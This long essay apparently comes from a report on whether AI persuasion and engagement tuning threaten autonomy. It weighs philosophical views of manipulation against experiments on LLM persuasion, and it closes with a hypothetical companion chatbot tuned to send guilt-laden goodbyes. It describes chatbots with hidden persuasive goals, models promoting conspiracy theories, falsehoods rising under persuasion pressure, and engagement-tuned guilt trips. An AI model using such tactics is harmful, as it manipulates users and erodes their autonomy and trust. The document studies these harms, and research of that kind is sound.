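Sarah Buss wrote in 2005 that our duty not to manipulate or deceive one another "has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides her argument into two parts. First, a manipulator usually relies on the target to make a choice. The companion's plea works only if Carol reads it, weighs it against her early shift and decides to stay, so the decision is still hers. Second, Buss uses courtship to argue that an autonomous person would not rationally reject all manipulative influence. Someone who hides his nerves on a first date, or waits a day before answering a message, is managing another person's feelings, and few people would want to give this up entirely.

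One reply to the first part is that people can make their own choices and still fail to achieve their goals. Suppose Carol stays because she wants to comfort someone lonely. If the companion feels nothing, she has given up forty minutes of sleep and comforted nobody. Her values and her ability to reason are intact, but a false belief has kept her from achieving a goal she chose autonomously, which is plausibly a loss of some form of autonomy.

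Against the second part, a defender can say that an autonomous person would accept only manipulation that isn't wrong. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, suggests two reasons why wearing cologne on a date hardly seems manipulative. Anyone who agrees to a date knows that such tactics are part of it and can take precautions. Cologne also relies on general facts about people, not on special knowledge of the person being dated. Neither reason applies easily to Carol. People have had little time to develop shared expectations about how a companion may behave at bedtime, and a companion that has stored a year of her conversations has plenty of special knowledge about her.

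Aylsworth argues in *Autonomy and Manipulation* that an advertiser may manipulate someone's desires if she accepts, or would accept, the process that produced them. A runner who tells a fitness app to shame her out of bed has accepted the process. Nobody asked Carol whether she accepted the process that produced her desires. Buss therefore gives critics good reason not to infer lost autonomy from manipulation alone, but they can still argue that autonomy was lost in particular cases.

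### Harmless manipulation

Cohen (2025) goes further than Buss and argues that manipulation is not typically bad. In his view, calling an influence manipulative means seeing it as operating a person like a machine. The comparison fits better when the influence exploits a psychological weakness, is hard to see through, has effects the target doesn't want, or is unexpected in the situation. An influence can have more or fewer of these features, so there is no sharp line between manipulation and other kinds of influence. Cohen thinks manipulation has a bad name because people think of the extreme cases. Milder manipulation acts as a "social lubricant", for example when someone uses charm to calm a nervous guest so that a conversation can start.

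In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen adds that no feature that makes actions wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in all manipulation. A chapter of his book, *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, argues that people often need to manipulate others to show respect, by being polite or protecting someone's privacy. Pretending not to notice that a colleague has been crying might be an example.

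Chatbots could smooth conversations in the same way. One might praise an essay's structure before explaining that the argument fails, and a companion chatbot might use a joke to get an anxious user to ring a friend. If Cohen is right, researchers will learn little about how much harm manipulative messages do by counting them.

But a neutral definition of manipulation still leaves one to explain why the wrongful cases are wrong. Cohen's features also fit the lonely goodbye fairly well. It exploits Carol's guilt, she cannot see how the tuning selected it, and it keeps her up when she meant to sleep. She could accept his whole theory and still place the message near the bad end of the range.

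Sophie Gibert argues from examples, several of which appear in *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024). A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the ties will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, hoping to provoke reckless shots. A lawyer picks an expert witness who is charismatic and a family man. Each makes somebody's reasoning worse, but Gibert thinks none of them wrongs anybody. She concludes that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right against interference. She rejects the idea that it is wrong because it prevents people from acting autonomously, in a summary reprinted on the website Soziopolis (*Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4*).

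Parmer replies that many people do object to such tactics in sales, courtrooms and sport, so Gibert can't assume the tactics are innocent. Even if they are permissible, the conventions of competition may explain why. Players put up with taunts for the sake of a good game, and the convention excuses something that would otherwise be wrong.

Parmer also discusses Molly, who truthfully tells Tom that Sue has only ever dated tall men. Tom is not tall, and Molly hopes he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert says this is wrong because Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer considers this ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of these rights and can invoke a right whenever an example requires one. It is also hard to see how such a theory could forbid misleading people but allow manipulating them.

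The point about conventions matters for AI because Carol never agreed to a contest with her companion over when she goes to bed, whereas basketball players know they are in a contest and shoppers know that the saleswoman wants a sale. Gibert's view doesn't excuse the company either, since a false plea of loneliness seems to infringe a right not to be misled at least as clearly as Molly's hint does. If Gibert is right, though, critics can't object to AI simply for being manipulative and have to name the right that each practice infringes.

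### The advertising precedent

In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire". He compared the consumer to a man whom demons fill with sudden passions for silk shirts, kitchenware, chamber pots and orange squash. If advertising had been as powerful as he thought, consumers would have lost most of their autonomy before AI could threaten it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very rarely manipulates its audience or undermines their autonomy. In 1997 Michael Phillips assembled a large body of empirical evidence and concluded that some advertising is manipulative but that critics vastly overestimate its influence on consumers. The power of subliminal advertising, which supposedly steers people with messages too brief to notice, has almost certainly been exaggerated.

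Crisp's *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire* answered Arrington by arguing that persuasive advertising creates desires in a way that removes the possibility of decision, which autonomy requires. This is partly a claim about how strong the effect is, so Phillips's evidence counts against it. A man who sees an advertisement for silk shirts, is briefly interested and doesn't buy one has clearly made a decision.

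The precedent gives sceptics about AI a reason to distrust any argument that infers a large effect from a clever method. How far it applies depends on how much a chatbot resembles an advertisement. Todd suggests that most advertising falls short of manipulation because marketers aim at groups and can use only general facts about psychology. A chatbot talks to one person and can change its approach after every reply. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, sees reason to worry that developments in psychology, the information sciences and the media will make manipulation more common and more effective. The differences between chatbots and advertisements are a good reason to measure the effects again, but they don't show that the effects are large.

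### Vigilance

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives an evolutionary explanation for why mass persuasion so often achieves less than its sponsors hope. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them, and listeners would do better to stop listening. Since people still communicate, they must have ways of filtering what others tell them, which Mercier calls open vigilance.

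People generally compare a claim with what they already believe. If the two clash, they tend to reject the claim unless they hear a good argument for it or have reason to trust the speaker. To decide whom to trust, they look for signs that the speaker knows the subject and shares their interests. Mercier thinks that people err more often by rejecting sound messages than by accepting false ones, and that propaganda and election campaigns mostly fail with audiences who were not already sympathetic.

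He also argues that many false beliefs have little effect on what people do. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a child abuse ring. One believer went there with a gun, but nearly all the others did nothing or left the restaurant a bad review. People who were truly convinced that children were in danger would surely have done more.

Recent sceptics apply similar reasoning to AI. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), argue that fears about generative AI in elections are overblown, partly because mass persuasion is hard and messages must still compete for people's attention. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They object that participants in tests of persuasive ability often have little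 or nothing to lose. Some tests only measure whether participants now believe a claim, and others measure whether they will give a small bonus to charity, which people often do unprompted. A much better test would be whether AI can persuade people to hand over their savings.

Vigilance requires information about the source, however. Carol can judge a colleague's advice by his record and by what he stands to gain. The companion sounds warm and well informed whatever its developer tuned it for, and she has no easy way to tell whether that purpose conflicts with her own. Mercier also accepts that good arguments change minds. A chatbot can produce relevant arguments on almost any subject within seconds, so an operator who wants to promote one side can have it present only the evidence in favour. Experiments on political persuasion measure how much this changes people's views.

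Besides, vigilance protects people's beliefs, but a system can hold their attention without changing what they believe. Carol may doubt that the companion is lonely and still find it hard to close the app. Mercier's argument is therefore much stronger against fears about persuasion tuning than against fears about engagement tuning.

### Dialogues about conspiracy theories

The best evidence that AI persuasion can benefit people comes from an experiment on conspiracy theories. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words, then had a three-round conversation with the LLM GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to argue against the theory. A control group talked to the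 model about something unrelated.

Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. It fell even among people whose belief was deeply entrenched, and belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell too. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 of them true and one misleading.

These conversations look like rational persuasion. In a follow-up, *Just the facts* (2025), the same three researchers found that the effect depended on the model presenting facts and evidence. Someone who gives up a false belief for good reasons is better placed to run her own life, so the AI system plausibly increased people's autonomy by changing their minds. The finding also fits Mercier's view that people respond to good arguments even on subjects where they have a reputation for ignoring them.

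A later paper from an overlapping team, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), complicates this. Costello and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,724 Americans, who discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to argue against the theory in some conversations and for it in others. A version without the usual safeguards raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the standard version produced very similar results. Participants rated the model more favourably when it promoted the theory, and trusted AI more afterwards.

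More encouragingly, a corrective conversation afterwards reversed the new beliefs, and an instruction to use only accurate information made the model much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Truth therefore has an advantage if the operator requires the model to be accurate, but users usually can't see the operator's instructions. The results show that a pleasant and convincing conversation is poor evidence that the system is helping, but not that a chatbot could convert a firm disbeliever, because the participants in the later experiments were undecided at the start.

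### Choices that critics dislike

Some sceptics worry more about the people who claim to detect manipulation than about manipulation itself. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that markets reward businesses for exploiting human weakness. According to Kling's *Phools and Their Money*, they define "phishing" as getting people to do things that serve the phisher's interests but not their own. A World Bank blog post quotes their view that this explains outcomes which "no one could possibly want".

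In *Cinnabon, Caskets, Catfood, and the Tyranny of Experts*, an angry response on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Sarah Skwire accuses Akerlof and Shiller of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. They criticise the airport chain Cinnabon for luring customers with the smell of 880-calorie rolls, but do not mention the bakery at Whole Foods, an upmarket grocer. They also describe how a funeral director arranges the caskets to tempt mourners towards one with a "Sea Mist" finish and a quilted velvet lining. Skwire suspects they simply find the casket tacky.

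She compares them with critics of the London poor a century earlier. Maud Pember Reeves reported in 1913 that working families spent up to a tenth of their budget on funeral insurance, which outsiders considered a waste. But these families were likely to lose at least one child, and a pauper's funeral lacked dignity. Once one knows this, the spending no longer looks like a mistake that has to be explained by manipulation.

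Carol's critics could make the same error. Someone with a spouse and a busy schedule may find it sad that anyone would talk to a chatbot past midnight, and conclude that the app must have tricked Carol. But she may work shifts that keep her awake when her friends are in bed, and she may value the conversation more than the sleep. If an official assumed that nobody could really want this and overrode her choice to protect her autonomy, the official would be damaging that autonomy.

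Skwire's objection works best against definitions like Akerlof and Shiller's, which require somebody to judge what is in the target's interest. It is much weaker against a complaint about method. A critic can object to the false plea of loneliness without having an opinion about how Carol should spend her nights. Skwire's last example even suggests a way to find out what people want. Shiller tasted his cat's gourmet food, found it disgusting and took this as evidence that the marketing had fooled him. Skwire replies that Shiller could have put down two dishes and watched which one the cat chose.

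### What would change each side's mind

Researchers could do something similar with AI companions by recruiting people who already use one at night and asking each to set a bedtime. Half, chosen at random, would get a companion with tuned goodbyes, and the rest would get one that just says goodnight. After a few months, the researchers would tell everyone how the developer had selected the goodbyes and let them choose which version to keep.

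Critics of engagement tuning should change their minds if both groups stopped equally close to their chosen bedtimes. They should also change their minds if the first group stayed up later, but most of its members knew how the goodbyes worked, kept them anyway and did not regret the lost sleep. These users would meet Christman's test because they would not feel alienated from their wish to stay. Sceptics should change their minds if the tuned goodbyes kept people up well past their bedtimes month after month, and most of those people either rejected the goodbyes once they understood them or repeatedly tried and failed to stop.

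Sceptics of the danger, such as Mercier, Narayanan and Kapoor, should change their minds if AI systems could persuade people to give up something substantial, such as their savings or a friendship, more often than skilled human persuaders can. The evidence would be stronger if false claims worked as well as true ones on people who were free to check them and ask others for advice. People who fear AI persuasion should reconsider if, outside paid experiments, systems told to mislead rarely changed the behaviour of people with that freedom, and if lasting changes of mind came almost entirely from accurate evidence.

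## How strongly AI persuades, and by what means

Critics and sceptics disagree partly about how much a conversation with an AI system changes people's views, and whether it does so by giving them reasons or by bypassing their judgement. Experiments can measure both. In most of the experiments, participants rate their agreement with a statement, usually about public policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chat by text with a large language model instructed to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group chats about something uncontroversial. If the first group finishes on average 10 points nearer the model's side than the control group, the effect is 10 percentage points. That average can come from many people changing their views slightly or a few changing them a lot.

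### The size of the effect

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest series of these experiments, covering 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. The chatbots shifted people's views by 9.4 points on average. Chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that the same model had written. Participants could leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

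The researchers also found that larger models were modestly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, which is further training after a model has learned to produce text, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. One method of persuasion tuning used a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This method raised a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger commercial one, but added less than a point on average to the commercial models.

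Changing the instructions required fewer resources and raised persuasiveness by up to 27%. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to present facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who disagreed at the start.

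*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's preferences between candidates in real elections. According to a news report on The Good Men Project, a model arguing for Kamala Harris in 2024 moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in the two previous elections. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans may have been harder to move because they had already heard most of the arguments about both candidates.

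Changing a rating on a scale requires no commitment, so it matters whether AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with AI models could get people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing was still a small commitment, which involved going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates. A conversation of about seven minutes had a large effect, raising the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

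### AI against skilled human persuaders

Studies comparing AI with human persuaders long gave unclear results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference between models and humans, but results varied widely between studies. Many of the human persuaders in such studies were ordinary online workers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger human persuaders and gave most of them time to prepare and cash prizes of up to £1,000. The people to be persuaded did not know whether they were chatting with a human or an AI.

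| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Among people who began on the opposite side, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up agreeing with it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of humans. No individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

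Forty-three human debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims but were not clearly more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without those limits, the AI produced 294 words in under a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write. The AI's advantage therefore seems to have come from how much it could write, and there is little sign that it understood its audience better than a good debater does.

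In the last experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The experiment compared the AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Canvassers increased donations by 6.6% of the bonus and the AI by 21.3%, a difference of nearly 15 pence per person. Canvassers may well lose some of their skill when typing to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people might do better face to face or with an audience that already trusts them.

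### More claims, and more false ones

The speed limit points to an explanation that the 2025 experiments had already suggested. In those experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight strategies from research on political persuasion. These included storytelling, moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (asking about people's experiences and listening to them). The instruction to provide information worked better than any other instruction, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

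The researchers counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims persuaded more people, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. Across all the versions they tested, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness. In the contest with human experts, the unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the slowed-down AI about 12. The same relationship held among the human persuaders. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, there was no clear difference in persuasiveness between people and AI.

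No study behind these results varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same, so part of the effect could come from something that tends to accompany many claims, such as better arguments. But when Lin and colleagues prevented the model from using facts, it became far less persuasive, which suggests that the claims themselves matter. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that factual information was among the strongest predictors of success out of the 27 strategies in Lin and colleagues' study.

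Many of the extra claims were wrong. Across the 2025 experiments, 81% of claims were more accurate than not, but the methods that raised persuasiveness tended to lower accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Lin and colleagues also found that models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though they had told the models to be truthful.

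The evidence suggests that lies do not persuade better than the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that false claims gave a model an advantage once they allowed for the total number of claims. They also told one model to use made-up information and found that it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because its share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. David Rand, who worked on both the 2025 study and the election experiments, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." The false claims more likely appear because a model pushed to produce many claims runs out of good ones.

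Getting people to act appears to depend on different things from changing their opinions. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no detectable correlation between how well a method changed opinions and how well it produced signatures. The information strategy was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at producing signatures, although it still raised signing by 16 percentage points. Helping people plan exactly how and when to sign did better, as did getting them to agree to small steps first. Combining all the strategies raised signing the most, by nearly 24 points.

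One reason may be that the methods affected different people. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A supporter who signs after a reminder has arguably done what she wanted anyway. This makes the effect on behaviour less worrying for autonomy than its size suggests, unless the model wore her down into signing a petition she would rather not have signed.

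### Fear, guilt and other manipulative cues

If AI systems persuade mainly by bypassing people's judgement, manipulative messages should work better than others. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers told it to use particular manipulative techniques in the steered condition, and not to deceive anyone or invent information in the unsteered condition. A third group instead read cards presenting only one side.

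Another model then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies in the steered condition and 8.8% in the unsteered condition. But participants in the steered condition mostly didn't change their minds or behaviour any more often. On public policy, both versions beat the cards on most measures, and the researchers found no significant difference between them. Steering made the model more persuasive in a few other cases. For example, it made people more confident in the investment they already preferred and led more of them to switch supplements.

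Some cues may have backfired. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while attacks on an opposing group and attempts to make people distrust their surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations within conversations, so the cause could run the other way, for example if a model appeals to guilt because the person is already resisting.

The results also varied widely by subject and country. The AI was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, where the unsteered version was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preference. Participants in India usually responded differently from those in the UK and the US. A developer therefore can't conclude from tests on British voters that a model is safe for people in India seeking health advice.

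The finding gives sceptics some support, because crude manipulation added little to ordinary advocacy. But it doesn't show that the unsteered conversations were free of manipulation. Both versions had a goal that participants didn't know about, which is enough to raise the concern about hidden influence, and a search for eight cues cannot detect that kind of influence. The result also leaves open whether guilt can keep Carol in an app. The researchers measured belief change, petition signing, donations and small purchases, and they list companionship among the settings that nobody has yet tested in this way.

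### Does it help to know the person?

Critics have long feared that AI would learn to exploit each person's weaknesses. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky described a possible "manipulation machine" that infers people's personalities from their writing and tailors political advertisements to them, with no human involved. Their experiments suggested that such tailoring works. The same year, Sandra Matz and colleagues found that messages an AI had fitted to a reader's psychological profile were more persuasive than general ones. Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) contrasts that result with larger studies that showed little benefit from tailoring.

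Those larger studies include the 2025 experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal information. They put each participant's initial opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on such information together with details like age and party, and trained reward models on the same kinds of information. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

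Studies disagree partly because they define personalisation differently and compare it with different things. A written advertisement can be tailored to a reader only if somebody supplies information about them. A chatbot can adapt to people's replies without being given personal data, so adding a short profile may make little difference. Poor tailoring can also make a message less effective. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two experiments on charity appeals. Correctly personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in the other, and messages tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse in both.

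The best current estimate is that a political chatbot becomes slightly more persuasive when it has a profile of the user, which weakens the fear that AI persuades by exploiting each person's secret vulnerabilities. But the profiles tested contained only a few facts and a paragraph of the user's opinions, and no experiment of this size has tested what a persuader could do with a year of a user's conversations.

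### Is a flood of facts rational persuasion?

Suppose Carol asks a chatbot about a proposed tax on flights. In 15 minutes it gives her 37 factual claims in favour and none against, and she changes her mind. This looks like rational persuasion, because she read evidence and drew a conclusion, and no one frightened or flattered her.

Rational persuasion, however, requires honest reasons that the other person can assess. Carol can judge whether the argument is coherent, but she can't check two or three statistics a minute. Participants in the contest with human experts were in the same position. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

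Readers have grounds to trust a textbook without looking up every figure, because its authors and publisher usually try to be accurate and would suffer if they weren't. Carol has no such grounds to trust a chatbot with instructions to win her over, so a defender can't justify her trust in it just by saying that people take most of their knowledge on trust. If she doesn't know about the instructions, she may trust the chatbot as she would a textbook.

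Even 37 true claims could mislead Carol if she believes she has heard a fair summary, because she will form a false idea of the evidence as a whole. On Noggle's view, the chatbot has then manipulated her by inducing a mistake. If she knows that it is arguing for one side, she can treat it as a jury treats a barrister and wait to hear the other. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so those results are harder to explain as hidden influence. But disclosure doesn't make false claims true, and it only helps if somebody presents the other side. Argyle observes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that the democratic ideal of persuasion works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions.

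Klenk's idea of manipulation as careless influence separates two methods that look the same to Carol. Truth plays no part in a reward model's scoring, so its influence is careless even when every sentence is accurate. Instructing a model to present high-quality facts and evidence gives some weight to reasons, and an operator who also checked the facts would give them more. The fall in accuracy shows why such checks are necessary. Neither method fits the idea of manipulation as pressure well, since participants could leave after two exchanges and most kept talking.

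A further difficulty is that nobody knows why more claims persuade better. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- Each claim adds a little weight to the case.
- A longer list is more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person.
- People take the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

In the first two explanations, people respond to reasons. In the third, 37 trivial points would have convinced Carol just as well, and the chatbot would be exploiting a mental shortcut. That would meet half of Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, and the other half would depend on whether she could easily have noticed this. Researchers could test these explanations by adding irrelevant facts to a few good arguments and checking whether the additions make them more persuasive.

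Sceptics can fairly reply that the standard is too high. Campaigners and newspapers also select their facts and get some wrong, and some of the models in the contest with human experts were more accurate than the experts. A mostly accurate conversation with an AI may leave voters better informed than a misleading leaflet would. The earlier experiments on conspiracy theories show that such conversations can work well when nearly all the AI's claims are true.

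Current evidence suggests that AI systems persuade people more by engaging their reasoning than by bypassing it, but they do so with material that people can't check. Whether people become better or worse able to decide for themselves therefore depends on the operator, who controls how accurate and balanced that material is. People lose independence even when the operator behaves well, because they can't know whether it is doing so.

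### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes of the conversation. Follow-ups show that much of the change fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. About a third remained after more than a month in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, according to the peer reviews published with it. In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the contest with human experts again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus, those who had talked to the AI gave no more than the others.

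A brief shift can still matter if it comes the day before an election, or if someone signs a contract that same afternoon. Repeated conversations might also make the effect last. But the fading is reassuring for autonomy, because it suggests that people's older views and other sources of information regain their influence after a single encounter.

### Persuasion in everyday use

The experiments also paid people to talk about a subject they had not chosen, whereas a persuader outside the laboratory has to work for an audience. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when an audience is not guaranteed. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with secret instructions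 to argue against their opinion on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The instructions were to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, for instance when someone asked about jobs or the economy.

The researchers expected almost everyone to encounter the argument. After five weeks only a third had, so they added an economics news story and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations. Even then, 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned. The secret campaign shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). At the end, other participants had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject, which shifted their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the question, the secret campaign would have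 moved the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Among people the campaign reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those whose habits gave it few, but they were no more persuaded. The secret mentions typically totalled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the effect had probably also faded by the final survey.

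Participants with the secret version rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would risk losing customers. These results weigh against the view that hidden influence is the main danger, since the hidden version had a weak effect and the open one a strong effect. They also fit Mercier's claim that people are vigilant about what others tell them, although participants were protected mostly because they seldom talked about the subject at all.

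People seldom talk to chatbots about elections. Velez and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting in one week of September 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found little systematic evidence that manipulation by AI is widespread or especially effective outside experiments, partly because getting a message in front of people often costs more than producing it.

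The field experiment was limited to a single issue, and it used deliberately restrained instructions and models that nobody had trained to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material. A determined company could probably persuade more effectively, and more people may come to ask chatbots how to vote. For now, the evidence supports the sceptics' doubts about secret political persuasion in everyday use, but it also supports the critics' concerns about long conversations with a system that is trying to change someone's mind.

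Almost all of this research concerns public questions, which most people can go weeks without discussing. Velez and colleagues' chatbot had to wait for someone to mention the economy. Carol's companion does not have to wait for a topic to come up, because she talks to it about her own life every night and has to decide each time when to stop.

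## Whether AI tuned for engagement weakens the ability to refuse

Critics of engagement tuning fear that it will make stopping harder for people like Carol. Relevant studies measure several different things. Carol may simply like her companion. She may open the app at eleven every night out of habit. She may depend on it, so that she feels wretched or copes badly when she can't use it. Or she may have lost some of her capacity to refuse, and find it very hard to stop even when she thinks she should.

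Liking, habit, dependence and a weakened ability to refuse can each occur without the others. Someone who depends on reading glasses has lost no autonomy, because she has no reason to give them up. Someone with a strong gaming habit may drop it easily when exams begin. The critics claim that AI tuned for engagement weakens the ability to refuse, so evidence of liking, habit or dependence supports their claim only indirectly.

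### How tuning favours one reply over another

When a user writes "I'm going to bed", an LLM gives many possible replies some probability, and the app sends one of them. The developer scores that reply, for instance by how long the user stays, and training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The cycle repeats as the adjusted model talks to more users. Models also generalise, so rewarding a few sad replies to goodbyes may produce a companion that sounds hurt whenever anyone leaves.

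In a hypothetical example, a company tests two goodbye messages on 1,000 users each, and the next morning it asks those who stayed whether they regret staying.

| Invented result | "Sleep well!" | "I'll be lonely without you" |
|---|---|---|
| Users who stay | 50 | 300 |
| Average extra minutes for those who stay | 10 | 12 |
| Total minutes gained | 500 | 3,600 |
| Users who stay and regret it | 10 | 200 |

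The lonely goodbye gains 3.6 minutes per user and the neutral one gains 0.5. Suppose the app starts by sending each message half the time. After every round, it multiplies each message's share by the minutes that message gains per user, then rescales the shares to total 100%. The lonely goodbye's share rises to 88% after one round and 98% after two. Two thirds of the people who stayed for it wish they hadn't, but their regret doesn't affect the shares because the app counts only minutes.

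The company could change the score, but a small change might not be enough. If it ignored every minute that users regretted, the lonely goodbye would still score higher, by 1,200 minutes to 400. If it subtracted the regretted minutes from the rest, the neutral goodbye would score higher, with plus 300 against minus 1,200. The company can subtract those minutes only if it asks users about regret.

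The behaviour an AI learns also depends on the signal used to tune it. Tuning for session length can reward a guilt trip that annoys people, as long as they stay to argue, while tuning for thumbs-up ratings is more likely to reward flattery.

At least one companion company has published results from tuning of this kind. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), by Robert Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research, describes a reward model like those in the persuasion experiments, except that it picked the replies that seemed most likely to keep people talking. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. The results don't show whether people stayed because they enjoyed the chatbot's company more or because they found it harder to leave.

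Companies that sell advertising have an extra reason to want long conversations. A company that charges a flat subscription needs customers to renew, but gains less from each additional minute. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, argues that OpenAI's decision in January 2026 to put advertisements in ChatGPT exposes chatbots to the incentives that degraded social media.

### Training on users' approval

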